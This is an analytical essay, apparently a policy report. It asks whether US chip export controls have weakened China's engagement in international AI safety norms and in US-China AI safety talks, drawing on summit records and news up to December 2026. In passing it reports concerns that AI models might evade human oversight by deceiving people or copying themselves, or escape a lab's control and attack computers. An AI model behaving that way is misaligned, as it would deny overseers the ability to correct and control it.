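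Morse and Keohane use the term "contested multilateralism" only when a dissatisfied coalition shifts its activity from an existing multilateral institution, with its own rules and mission, to another institution whose rules or practices conflict with or differ significantly from those of the first. The chip dispute fits this definition poorly because American export licensing is one government's policy, which China cannot reform from within or leave for a rival version. A body that China founded out of anger over chips would count only if it challenged the rules or practices of an existing multilateral institution, such as a forum on AI safety.

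Morse and Keohane's account of how such contests begin gives little weight to lost goods. A contest begins when a coalition with somewhere else to go fails to change an institution from inside, and the institution does not adapt to keep it. Institutions normally do adapt, but they may not if their members don't believe the coalition will leave, or if someone with a veto blocks the change. This account predicts that China would build a rival safety body after trying and failing to gain a larger voice in an existing one, with or without chip controls. Morse and Keohane also suggest, but have not tested, that contests are more common where several institutions already share authority. AI governance fits that description regardless of chip controls.

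Founding a rival body may help cooperation later. *Contested multilateralism as credible signaling* argues that doing so reduces the gains from cooperation in the short run but convinces the other side that the dissatisfied states are serious, because they accept losses themselves to do it. The two institutions may then reach an accommodation that leaves everyone better off. If so, the weakening of shared norms that the Chinese argument predicts might last some years and then reverse.

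### Holding out for better terms

In practice, a state that would gain 3 by joining a norm may refuse for a while if it expects refusal to bring better terms worth 5. The participation condition doesn't cover this case because it assumes a take-it-or-leave-it offer. Holding out works only if the other states need the state to join and believe its threat to stay out.

Lipscy argues in *Renegotiating the World Order* that the credibility of a member's threat to leave an institution depends on the institution's policy area. Many kinds of donor can give development aid, while there are good reasons to concentrate the management of financial crises in one institution with worldwide reach. In the early 1980s Japan demanded more influence in both the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund (IMF), and got its way much faster in the World Bank, a development lender with many competitors. An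 institution adjusts when its members have good alternatives and can credibly threaten to leave, but can otherwise ignore their demands. *Explaining Institutional Change* likewise links weak competition to slow changes in who holds influence.

Lipscy's theory, applied to AI, distinguishes tasks that many bodies could perform from tasks that few could. Many governments can train foreign officials or write voluntary testing guidelines, so Western-led forums that do this work would have to give China a greater say or risk losing members to a body that does. Prompt and authoritative warning of an accident in an American laboratory is much harder to find elsewhere. With or without chip controls, China cannot threaten to get that warning from a body in Shanghai instead.

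Kastner, Pearson and Rector (2016), in *Invest, Hold Up, or Accept?*, apply similar reasoning to China and also consider whether a regime needs China. They argue that a rising power invests in a regime when its outside options are relatively poor. When those options are good, it free-rides if the regime can manage without it, but threatens to withhold support to win concessions if it seems indispensable. They call this hold-up. According to the Graduate Institute's *E-book of the Week* (2020), their later book compares the rising power's options with those of the established powers.

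The theory is useful here because it allows a government to behave differently on different issues and to change over time. The book's chapter headings, listed under Kastner (2020), describe China moving from acceptance to hold-up in global finance and from hold-up to investment in climate negotiations.

For AI, this theory predicts that China will invest in accident notification, where it has no good alternative. China is most likely to hold out over a training cap. A cap that excluded the second most advanced AI power would protect nobody very well, so China could demand major concessions for signing, perhaps including chips. Chip controls could make China more or less willing to accept limits. If they set Chinese laboratories far back, racing alone becomes a poor option and China should invest in limits. If China catches up using its own chips, it should hold out, because it has a good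 alternative and others need its signature.

This also gives a way to tell bargaining from a real lack of stake in safety norms. A government that is bargaining would demand chips as a condition of joining the agreements where others need it most. It would still join a hotline, which a government with no stake would refuse under the strong form of the Chinese argument.

### What the formula leaves out

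A state that distrusts the leader's motives has less reason to accept any norm that depends on the leader's restraint. The state that is behind gains 5 from a training limit only if the leader complies. If it puts the chance of that at p, accepting the limit is worthwhile only when 2 + 5p − 4 > 0, so p must be above 40%. Chip controls may make a limit more valuable to China but also undermine its confidence that Washington would respect one. The hotline is still worth 2 even if the rival shows no restraint, as long as the warnings are mostly honest.

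Resentment is harder to put into numbers. Lipscy lists domination by a single country among the sources of dissatisfaction with international institutions, and opens with an example of injured status. In 1926 Brazil announced that it would leave the League of Nations, the forerunner of the United Nations, because the League planned to give Germany a permanent seat on its Council and refused one to Brazil. Brazil turned down a compromise "semi-permanent" seat and never came back. Saying that Brazil put a very high value on status explains the decision only after the fact. Resentment seems more likely to sink an agreement worth 1 than one worth 3, and resentment that fades only causes delay, as in the weak form of the Chinese argument.

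The formula also treats a state as a single decision-maker. Chinese chipmakers gain customers when Nvidia cannot sell in China, so a deal that traded safety commitments for American chips would hurt them and help Chinese AI labs. Leaders may also fear looking weak at home if they sign a deal soon after new export controls.

Access is also worth less to Beijing if the next American administration can withdraw it, and Washington has already reversed its chip policy more than once. If Beijing thought promised access had only an even chance of lasting, a club standard that needs an expected value of access (A) of 2 would have to offer chips worth 4.

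## Has China withdrawn from international AI safety forums since the chip controls began?

China has kept attending these forums. Between February 2023 and February 2026, governments drew up seven joint statements on AI at international summits, four about AI in general and three about its military use. China signed four, and the United States signed five.

If losing access to compute makes China less willing to take part, its refusals should come mostly after Washington tightens the controls. The table shows China's record of participation and three United Nations resolutions from the same years.

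| Date | Event | China's part | China signed | US signed | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | Military AI summit, The Hague | Took part | Yes | Yes | Press reports |
| November 2023 | AI Safety Summit, Bletchley Park | Vice-minister; invited to the ministers' meeting only | Yes | Yes | Official list |
| March 2024 | UN resolution on safe AI, proposed by the US | Member | No vote | No vote | Not applicable |
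| May 2024 | AI Seoul Summit | Officials; invited to the ministers' meeting only | No | Yes | Official list |
| July 2024 | UN resolution on helping countries build AI capacity, proposed by China | Member | No vote | No vote | Not applicable |
| September 2024 | Military AI summit, Seoul | Sent a delegation | No | Yes | Press reports |
| February 2025 | AI Action Summit, Paris | Vice premier | Yes | No | Official list |
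| August 2025 | UN resolution creating a scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI | Member | No vote | No vote | Not applicable |
| February 2026 | Military AI summit, A Coruña | Took part | No | No | Press reports |
| February 2026 | AI Impact Summit, New Delhi | Vice-minister | Yes | Yes | Official list |

American allies hosted six of the seven summits, all except the one in New Delhi. China signed the statements from three of those six, so it has not limited its signing to summits with friendlier hosts.

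### From Bletchley to New Delhi

The first AI Safety Summit opened at Bletchley Park in England on 1 November 2023, about two weeks after the United States had extended its chip controls. China still sent Wu Zhaohui, its vice-minister of science and technology. According to Reuters' *China, US and EU agree to work together on artificial intelligence safety* (2023), he said Beijing was ready to increase collaboration on an international "governance framework".

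The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists China among the "countries represented". The list evidently records endorsement as well as attendance, since the British government later noted beneath it that New Zealand had "joined the commitment". The listed governments agreed that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" through misuse or a failure of control. They resolved to build a shared scientific understanding of these risks and to develop their own policies in response, which might differ from country to country. China thus endorsed a description of the danger that most Western safety researchers would accept, but it took on no specific duty.

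The next statement, from the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, was more specific. In it, ministers agreed for the first time to develop shared risk thresholds, meaning levels of capability at which a model would pose "severe risks" unless its developer added safeguards. Their two main examples were a model that meaningfully helps non-state groups to make chemical or biological weapons and a model that evades human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or copying itself. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* records that the United States, 26 other countries and the European Union signed. China attended but did not sign. The British government wrote that China had "participated in-person" and engaged in the safety discussions, and Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Results of Parliamentary Vice-Minister for Internal Affairs and Communications,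 Nishida Shoji's participation* (2024) also lists it among the governments present.

The British government did not explain why China did not sign at Seoul. Resentment over the chip controls may have been a factor, but the last major tightening was seven months earlier, and China had signed at Bletchley soon after it. The more obvious difference between the two summits is that the Seoul signatories agreed to set risk thresholds that their own developers might one day cross.

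In January 2025, the Biden administration announced the AI Diffusion Rule, which put China in the tier with no access to chips. China still sent Vice Premier Zhang Guoqing, who outranked its representative at Bletchley, to the AI Action Summit in Paris a month later, and it signed the final statement. The Hong Kong broadcaster RTHK (2025) reported that the United States and Britain did not sign.

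Much of the AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) deals with access to AI, jobs, energy and the gap between rich and poor countries. In a short paragraph on trust and safety, its signatories praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits and noted the voluntary commitments made there, but added no new safety thresholds. They also wanted AI to develop without "market concentration", a goal that suits a country trying to reduce its dependence on Nvidia. China's signature in Paris is good evidence that it still wanted to take part in the summits, but weaker evidence that it accepted rules on dangerous models.

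The New Delhi declaration of February 2026 was even easier to sign. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) described it as nonbinding and reported that both China and the United States had endorsed it. The list published for the AI Impact Summit (2026) has 87 countries, including Russia and Iran, which American rules also cut off from advanced chips. Being denied chips did not stop China, Russia or Iran from signing. But a government could sign the security provisions without changing anything, because the signatories mainly recognised the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures" and suitable policy frameworks, and did not mention catastrophic harm or loss of control.

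Reports differ on how much effort China put into the New Delhi summit. Time magazine described China as "all but absent" and noted that China is India's strategic adversary. The summit also fell in the week of the Lunar New Year. But Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance (I-AIIG, 2026) reported that Vice Minister Chen Jiachang addressed the plenary session. The institute's vice dean, Liang Zheng, had joined several rounds of preparatory talks as the Chinese expert in one of the working groups and made detailed recommendations on the summit's final documents. China seems to have sent few people but put some effort into the documents.

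### The military summits

China's record on military AI looks more like a withdrawal. It signed in 2023 and declined in 2024 and 2026.

The first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain took place in The Hague four months after the original chip controls. China and the United States both signed its "call to action", according to Reuters' *US, China, other nations urge 'responsible' use of military artificial intelligence*. Just Security's *Globalizing Responsible AI in the Military Domain by the REAIM Summit* reports that every permanent member of the UN Security Council except Russia agreed to it. The signatories agreed to very little, since they only "underline the need" to put responsible use higher on the political agenda, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *REAIM 2023 Endorsing Countries and Territories* (2023).

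At the second summit, in Seoul in September 2024, China was one of about 30 countries that did not endorse the "blueprint for action", while 61 did, according to the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *U.S.-China Competition Looms Large at Seoul Summit*. Lee reports in *Sixty countries endorse 'blueprint' for AI use in military; China opts out* that officials called the blueprint "more action-oriented" than its predecessor.

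AFP's *China refuses to sign agreement to ban AI from controlling nuclear weapons* (2024) highlighted the blueprint's principle that humans should make the key decisions on using nuclear weapons. China is unlikely to have objected to that principle, because Xi affirmed much the same thing with Biden two months later. It may have disliked another part of the document, or the forum. Reuters noted that even when China signed in The Hague, it recommended working through the UN. Neither explanation depends on the chip controls, which had last undergone a major tightening eleven months before China's refusal.

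The third summit, in A Coruña in Spain, is the hardest to explain with the Chinese argument. According to Gamereactor's *United States and China refuse to sign international military AI declaration*, a short item based on Reuters reporting, only 35 of more than 80 countries signed. China declined a few weeks after Washington had eased the controls by opening the way for H200 sales to China. Later that month it signed the statement in New Delhi under the same chip rules, so the subjects of the two statements, rather than the chips, explain the difference.

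Support for these military statements also fell from 61 countries to 35 in seventeen months, and the United States was among those that dropped out. Officials at A Coruña said that a state that accepts limits may fall behind rivals that do not. They also blamed strained relations between Washington and its European allies. Those pressures would probably have affected China even without the chip controls.

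### At the United Nations

China has cooperated most at the UN, as one would expect, since it has a veto in the Security Council and many supporters in the General Assembly. The March 2024 resolution is the most useful test of that cooperation, because the United States proposed it five months after tightening its chip rules. The Assembly adopted it without a vote, though any member could have asked for one. In July the Assembly adopted China's resolution on capacity-building, also without a vote. China still champions that resolution, and in New Delhi Chen promised to work with other countries to carry it out.

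Governments that signed in Paris had also reaffirmed their commitment to set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, an expert group that assesses evidence on risks and benefits, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum for governments. The UN General Assembly created both in August 2025. A month later Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI, while China endorsed multilateral oversight. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026), a prize essay by Yaqi Li, argues that the two countries had reversed their roles from two years earlier.

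The reversal is a little overstated, since in October 2023 China had already proposed a UN institution to govern AI. But by 2025 the United States, which had denied China the chips, was more hostile to global AI rules than China was.

### Do refusals follow tightenings?

Three of the seven statements came within five months after a tightening of the chip controls, and China signed all three: The Hague after the first controls, Bletchley after the October 2023 update, and Paris after the announcement of the Diffusion Rule. Of its three refusals, two came seven and eleven months after a tightening, and the third came a few weeks after an easing. This pattern is close to the opposite of what we would expect if the argument were right.

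China's signing of all three statements that followed a tightening could still be luck. There are 35 ways to pick three of the seven statements, and China signed all three in four of them. If the timing of chip rules had nothing to do with China's decisions, this would therefore happen about 11% of the time. The five-month window is also arbitrary. An eight-month window would include the AI Seoul Summit, and China would then have signed three of the four statements that followed a tightening and one of the other three. The prediction fails with either window, but seven decisions are far too few to prove that chip controls have no effect. It is too early to test the November 2026 rule on rented computing power.

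The dates also cannot show whether a grievance is building slowly. The table cannot rule out that China would have signed in Seoul in May 2024 without the controls. If resentment were accumulating, though, China would probably have been least willing to sign in 2025 and 2026, but it signed two of three documents in those years.

The content of a statement predicts China's choice better than its date does. China signed statements of general principles but not those with more definite commitments, such as thresholds for severe risk or a plan for military AI. This pattern fits all seven statements, although knowing who signed a statement can bias the judgment of how demanding it was. The pattern gives the Chinese argument some support, because a state that sees little benefit in Western-led norms would agree only to statements that required nothing of it. But an ordinary great power that dislikes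 constraints would do the same. The United States refused two of the seven statements, and no one was denying it chips.

### The network China does not belong to

China's exclusion from the leaders' talks at two AI summits bears directly on safety norms and has little to do with hardware. *The AI Seoul Summit*, by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, explains that the hosts at both Bletchley and Seoul invited China only to the ministers' meeting. Heads of government discussed the testing of AI models in a separate meeting without China.

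After Bletchley, several governments founded AI safety institutes, public bodies that study how to test advanced models. On 21 May 2024, at the leaders' session of the Seoul summit, ten countries and the European Union agreed that these institutes would cooperate as a network. The UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024) lists the countries as Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States, and traces the plan to the leaders' session on safety testing at Bletchley. Kenya had joined by the network's first meeting that November. China was not invited to either leaders' session.

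It is unclear whether China ever asked to join or whether any member proposed inviting it. China was excluded in the full sense if the members turned down an application, but if Beijing never tried to join, the network is a project among American partners. China had no comparable institute in May 2024, but that cannot fully explain its absence, because South Korea and Canada had only announced theirs when they signed.

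The group has been called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science since December 2025. The United States had already renamed its own institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Li sees the removal of the word "safety" as part of Washington's shift in focus from shared risks to competition. The network still works on how to measure what AI systems can do, and if its methods become standard, Chinese developers will face tests that China did not help design.

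This is the most convincing form of the Chinese argument's second premise, that China gains little from norms it did not help to write. It would hold even if Nvidia could sell to China freely. An invitation would help address it, whereas the H200 licences of January 2026 did not.

The closest thing to a Chinese walkout in these years also came after people were excluded. In 2026, the organisers of NeurIPS, a leading AI research conference, refused papers from certain Chinese scholars and barred them from peer review because of American sanctions. The China Association for Science and Technology and several scientific societies then shunned the conference, according to CoinGeek's *Chinese groups push for neutral global AI governance*. Weeks later, 16 societies affiliated with the association launched their own AI governance group and condemned "exclusive 'small circles'".

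CoinGeek, a blockchain news site, is not an ideal authority on Chinese science policy. If its account is right, exclusion led to withdrawal and then to a parallel institution within weeks, as the Chinese argument describes. But NeurIPS is a research conference rather than a safety forum, and the sanctions shut out scholars, so the episode is weak evidence about the effects of chip controls. Chinese researchers have taken part where the host let them in. Some were among the 88 people from 11 countries who signed the Singapore Consensus, a list of AI safety research priorities from a 2025 conference hosted by Singapore's government.

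### Safety rules inside China

Signing a nonbinding statement mostly shows that a government does not mind being associated with it. The rules China sets for its own developers are better evidence of commitment, since Chinese companies can have to spend time and money complying with them.

In September 2024, the same week that China declined the military blueprint in Seoul, its national cybersecurity standards committee published an AI Safety Governance Framework, followed by a second version a year later. Among many other risks, the framework covers the use of AI to help make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons and humans losing control of advanced systems. These are close to the two severe risks in the Seoul ministers' statement, which China had left unsigned four months earlier. So China seems to agree with much of the statement's view of the risks. It may have objected to settling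 thresholds with other governments, or to doing so in that forum, though no official has said so. The framework is guidance and not law, so it is limited evidence of China's position.

Chinese companies have also made safety commitments since the controls began. Seven months after the controls were tightened, the Chinese developer Zhipu AI was one of 16 firms that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Western-led AI Seoul Summit. The signatories promised to publish frameworks for measuring the risks of their most advanced models, and the British technology secretary described the thresholds in those frameworks as points beyond which companies would not release a model. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, made safety commitments at home without any foreign government asking them to. They promised to set up safety teams and to attack their own models to find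 dangerous flaws, which Western laboratories also do and call red-teaming.

China also created a counterpart to the foreign safety institutes, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA). Li says it launched in February 2025, the same week as the Paris summit, while MIRI dates the launch to June. Its founders included scientists from the Chinese Academy of Sciences, Tsinghua University and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. A Carnegie Endowment study cited by Li calls it a "loose coalition" rather than an independent institute. Two of its members are agencies with direct government ties, which gives it influence in Beijing but makes some Western researchers wonder whether its scientists express their own views.

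One of CnAISDA's leaders, the computer scientist Andrew Yao, warned in June 2025 that sufficiently intelligent models "will deceive people". The ministers in Seoul had also worried that models could use deception to evade oversight. But agreement about the danger does not let either side check the other's models. To learn whether a Chinese company has found such behaviour and how it responded, foreign governments still rely on what the company or Beijing chooses to disclose, and Beijing relies on similar disclosures about American models.

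## Have chip restrictions blocked AI safety talks between the United States and China?

Chip restrictions have not stopped the talks, though they may have made them slower and less substantive. Biden and Xi agreed to open talks on AI about a month after Washington tightened its controls in October 2023. Three years later, Trump and Xi discussed human control of AI three days after Washington restricted rented computing power. Between those two events, the two governments went 28 months without a formal session on AI. The chip dispute was only one of several likely reasons for that gap.

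### Geneva and Lima

The agreement that Biden and Xi reached near San Francisco in November 2023 led to a meeting in Geneva on 14 May 2024, the first between their governments devoted to AI. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, a newsletter post, compares the summaries each government published afterwards. The Americans called the discussion "candid and constructive" and the Chinese called it "in-depth, professional, and constructive". The two governments issued no joint statement and agreed on no projects.

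American officials also raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China. Chinese officials objected to American pressure on China's AI sector, including the export controls on chips. So China did bring the chip dispute into a safety meeting, as one would expect from the Chinese argument, but both governments signalled afterwards that they wanted to keep talking.

The make-up of the Chinese team may help explain this. The foreign ministry's North America department led it, and ministries with technical expertise had supporting roles. Geopolitechs infers that Beijing saw the dialogue largely as a way to steady the whole relationship, as earlier climate talks had done. If that is right, chip controls have opposite effects on the talks, because they damage the relationship but also give Beijing more reason to use the talks to steady it.

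The United States and China produced one substantive statement during the Biden period, an affirmation of human control over nuclear weapons that the White House announced at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Lima in November 2024. The statement did not require either leader to give up weapons or chips, and it included no means of verification.

### Who let the talks lapse?

Geopolitechs attributes the lapse in safety talks mainly to Washington, where the Trump administration that took office in January 2025 was "relatively lukewarm" about a safety dialogue. It reports that negotiations over AI centred on chip controls and compute instead. The dates alone could suggest that the AI Diffusion Rule was to blame, since the Biden administration announced it days before Trump returned to office, but China was still sending senior people to AI meetings at that time, including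 a vice premier to Paris in February 2025.

The chip dispute could also have hurt the talks by taking up the time officials had for AI. This harm from the controls would differ from the one in the Chinese argument because it could occur without China refusing anything.

Talks resumed after Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. On 19 May, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun announced that the two leaders had agreed to start a government-to-government dialogue on AI. The White House had made no formal announcement by then, and Trump sounded unsure in an interview with Fox News, saying he wanted "some guardrails" but found it hard to propose them "when we are competing with each other". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was more definite, promising a protocol on best practices to keep powerful models away from non-state groups.

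The United States had begun to consider licences for Nvidia's H200 chips four months earlier, so an easing of the controls came before the new dialogue. Beijing may have valued the gesture, but it probably wasn't why China agreed to talk, because China made little use of the chips. Bessent said in November that there had been "a paucity of orders" for the H200, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

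### The September dialogue and the incident channel

The first session of the new dialogue took place in September 2026, just before Xi's state visit to Washington. Vice Premier He Lifeng and Bessent led it, according to *商务部：在中美经贸磋商机制下，双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* (2026), a National Business Daily report on a briefing by China's Commerce Ministry. Some later coverage called the session planned for November the "first", which contradicts the ministry's account. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) also reports the ministry's spokesperson as saying that the September session was the first under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism.

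Putting AI safety under a trade mechanism matters for the Chinese argument because the lead trade negotiators now run the dialogue, instead of the diplomats and security officials who ran it in 2024. Bessent also takes part in Washington's internal dispute over chips. In November he said he was frustrated that the Commerce Department had been slow to restrict exports of certain Nvidia chips to China, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. A Chinese negotiator who wanted to exchange safety commitments for chips would therefore be talking to someone with a strong interest in chip policy, though he favours tighter limits. The topics that China's Commerce Ministry listed for the September 2026 round include tariffs, the new trade and investment boards and an extension of the existing trade arrangement. Export controls are not listed, although the negotiators may have discussed them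 privately.

After the state visit, Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported that the two countries had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next round in November, and to set up a communication channel for AI-related incidents. The White House gave nearly the same account, but called the talks a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and promised the next exchange "by November", according to ChinaTechNews' *US, China agree on AI incident channel* (2026). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought the new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating.

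The channel is narrower than what China usually asks for. At a briefing on 28 September, a foreign journalist told Guo that China had long wanted broad multilateral rules, while the Americans preferred something limited to safety and warnings, and that the new mechanism looked more like the American idea. The journalist asked whether China was changing its position. Sputnik's *中国外交部谈中美人工智能对话机制* (2026) reports that Guo replied that the United Nations should remain the main channel for governing AI. Xinhua's *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部* (2026) reports that he also described talks with Washington as part of building a stable relationship between the two countries.

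Although China was still subject to chip controls and had no public promise of relief, it accepted a narrow arrangement that suited the United States. If the strong form of the Chinese argument were right, China would have refused.

### The week of the Shenzhen meeting

The best available test came in November 2026, when the United States issued a new restriction in the same week as a summit. The US Commerce Department released its rule on rented computing power on Monday 16 November. On Tuesday, China's Commerce Ministry expressed "strong dissatisfaction and firm opposition" and threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted (The Straits Times, *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*). In the same statement, it asked the United States to resume settling differences through consultation. Guo called the rule economic coercion and "long-arm jurisdiction" (Xinhua, *U.S.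 chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"*, 2026).

On Wednesday Xi met Trump at Shenzhen airport, a courtesy he had not shown any other leader since taking office, according to CNA. They held talks on Thursday, the day the rule took effect. Xi told Trump that the two countries should prevent security risks from AI and keep it under human control, according to Xinhua, as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Neither China's readout nor Trump's opening remarks mentioned chips. On Friday Bessent told CNBC that both presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI.

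China's ministries protested loudly about the chip restrictions, but President Xi Jinping kept discussing AI risk. If the restrictions had blocked safety talks, Xi would probably have dropped the subject or publicly demanded relief from the restrictions first. He may have raised chips in private, since a government's readout of a meeting includes only what that government wants known.

The week was an easy test in some respects, however. Xi was hosting the APEC summit, and a row with Trump would have spoiled it. Trump had also put off tougher chip limits, according to American media reports relayed by CNA, and explained, "I don't think you want to insult China just before you get there." Much of the rule's effect was still to come because of the grace period for data centres with large Chinese customers. China did not walk out immediately, but three days is too short a period to rule out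 a slower withdrawal.

Guo Shan of the consultancy Hutong Research told CNA that AI safety talks had probably become less likely. She attributed this to a scandal over Nvidia chips allegedly diverted to China and to the fight it had set off inside the Trump administration. She said Beijing does not "really know who they can talk to". Her account gives some support to the weak form of the argument, since the fight is partly about chip policy. But the obstacle she describes is confusion in Washington, which China could face even if it had access to all Nvidia chips.

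Other talks meant to reduce risk also went ahead that week. The two countries' navies and air forces met in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November to discuss how to avoid collisions and other incidents, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026).

### Has China retaliated?

It is unclear whether Beijing has carried out its threat. On 1 December the Commerce Ministry listed the rule on overseas computing power among many American measures that it said went against the leaders' consensus, according to UDN's *美政府示警大陸投資風險 陸商務部批：惡意干涉中國內政*. In the statement, the ministry asked Washington to stop but did not announce a countermeasure against that rule.

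China has taken or proposed other trade measures that might be a response. It put legged robots under export control, according to a headline that ran with 蕭's *商務部：美「商業風險提示」顛倒黑白 對中國法規污蔑抹黑*, but that could equally be a reply to the American restrictions on Chinese humanoid robots. Gulf News' *China warns US against imposing a 'technological iron curtain' through export curbs* reported on 4 December that Beijing had also proposed export controls on Chinese AI tools that can hack computer systems and were trained on sensitive data. These controls could be retaliation, but they would also keep a dangerous capability from spreading, which is close to Washington's stated reason for its own controls.

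An earlier dispute suggests that if Beijing chose to retaliate, it would use trade measures rather than withdraw from AI safety talks. In September 2025 the United States extended export restrictions to the subsidiaries of blacklisted companies. A month later China imposed sweeping controls on rare earths, the metals that many electronic and military products need, and both sides then shelved their measures under a trade truce. The rare earth controls put immediate pressure on American industry. Cancelling a safety dialogue would have applied much less pressure, because the Trump administration had shown little interest in one. But China had no such dialogue to cancel in 2025, so the episode cannot show that it would have spared one.

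### What works in practice

Most of what Washington and Beijing have announced on AI since May 2026 consists of agreements to talk that place no limits on what either government does. Some of these arrangements may not exist yet.

| Item | Announced by | Public detail | Known to be working by 4 December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI dialogue | Both governments | One session in September; next planned for 27 November | Met at least once |
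| Incident channel | Both governments | No public threshold for an alert | Not working in mid-November; no later confirmation |
| Exchange of testing methods | Bessent | He expects it; no date | No exchange reported |
| Human involvement in military decisions | Bessent | Spoken remarks; no joint text | No known way to monitor it |

The most important gap in the evidence is whether the second session took place. On 21 November the Taiwanese outlet UDN reported, in *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, that both sides had confirmed the session for the 27th and were preparing it under the trade mechanism. On 24 November, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described it as upcoming. News reports over the following week appear neither to confirm that it took place nor to mention either side calling it off. A cancellation that Beijing blamed on the chip rule would be the best evidence so far for the weak form, and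 a normal session would be evidence against it.

American officials also gave different impressions of how far the talks had come. On 10 November Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations that work on the dialogue had begun and that the two countries were setting up a direct channel for prompt warnings, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). He also expected them to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release. The same day, Secretary of State Marco Rubio described conversations "at a technical level" and said there was nothing to announce, according to IANS's *US-China AI talks still unfinished, says Rubio* (2026).

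EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted a week later that public statements did not explain who would staff the incident channel or what would follow an alert. The channel will not be useful until both are settled. If an American laboratory lost control of a model that was attacking computers around the world, someone in Washington would have to decide that this counted as an incident and tell a counterpart in Beijing who had the authority to act. Without agreed thresholds, each government can decide that its own accident was too small to report. The two governments can settle these details while American chip controls remain in place.

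The military understanding is also loose. Bessent first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and then that no "major military operation" should begin without a human involved. The second version would allow a commander to approve an operation and leave individual strikes to machines. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* raises this problem and notes that China's readout mentions human control of AI in general but no limits on particular military systems. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* did not find the understanding in any written statement released after the talks. Neither government has explained how it would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

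The 2024 statement on nuclear weapons is therefore firmer on paper, because it covers one clearly defined decision and the White House published it. The 2026 understanding would cover far more military activity if both governments mean it and agree on what it requires.

Chip controls may not fully explain why the commitments are so thin, because Washington has its own reasons to keep them that way. Trump told APEC leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, although he also told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted moderate safety rules. Bessent stressed that the military understanding would not affect the competition for AI supremacy and that American laboratories had to keep their lead.

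Influential Chinese experts also oppose slowing AI development. At a forum in Hong Kong in early December, Gao Wen, a member of China's national AI advisory committee, rejected calls from the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down, saying development came first. Gong Ke, who directs a Chinese institute for AI strategy, suggested treating AI like civil aviation, with safety standards and mandatory incident reports. DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı* reports that the Chinese experts favoured working with the United States on safety risks. This fits China's record of signing general principles but not firmer commitments.

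### What else could have kept the talks going?

The trade truce gives both governments a reason to avoid a break over chips. The United States lowered tariffs and China suspended additional controls on rare earths, according to UDN's *陸前首席談判代表：中美1月貿易會談 將開啟新篇章*. Trade talks also continued after the November rule, and a working group on agriculture met in Beijing for the first time a week later, as Anews' *China, US hold 1st farm trade talks under Board of Trade* (2026) reports. AI safety may therefore have stayed on the agenda because neither side wanted to disrupt the other talks. But the truce alone does not explain why the two governments added AI, since it dates from October 2025 and they did not agree on an AI dialogue until May 2026.

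Both leaders also wanted the relationship to look stable. Trump's party had just lost both chambers of Congress, and James Chen of Tamkang University in Taipei told CNA that Trump "desperately needed a win". Chim Lee of the Economist Intelligence Unit thought Beijing saw Trump as a check on harder-line voices in Washington. If Lee is right, Beijing has good reason to blame the Commerce Department for a chip rule and stay on good terms with the president. This wish for stability explains the week in Shenzhen well, but it explains the choice of AI as a subject less well, since the leaders could have shown goodwill on many other subjects.

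Alarm over the models of 2026 explains that choice better. When Bessent announced the talks in May, he spoke of a sudden jump in capability with Anthropic's Mythos model and said he expected similar jumps from OpenAI and Google. By November he was also warning of "dangerous" Chinese models that people were using in cyberattacks. On the Chinese side, Xue Lan of Tsinghua University said at the Hong Kong forum that AI systems had already begun to help improve their successors. Washington also had a more self-interested motive. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) cites former American officials who argued that safety talks let the United States see China's advances and vulnerabilities.

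The most likely account combines these explanations. New models gave both governments a reason to put AI on the agenda in 2026, and the truce and the leaders' wish for calm helped keep it there when Washington tightened the chip rules. The controls may still have delayed or limited the talks, but Washington's lack of interest in 2025 and its dislike of binding rules would have held them back anyway.

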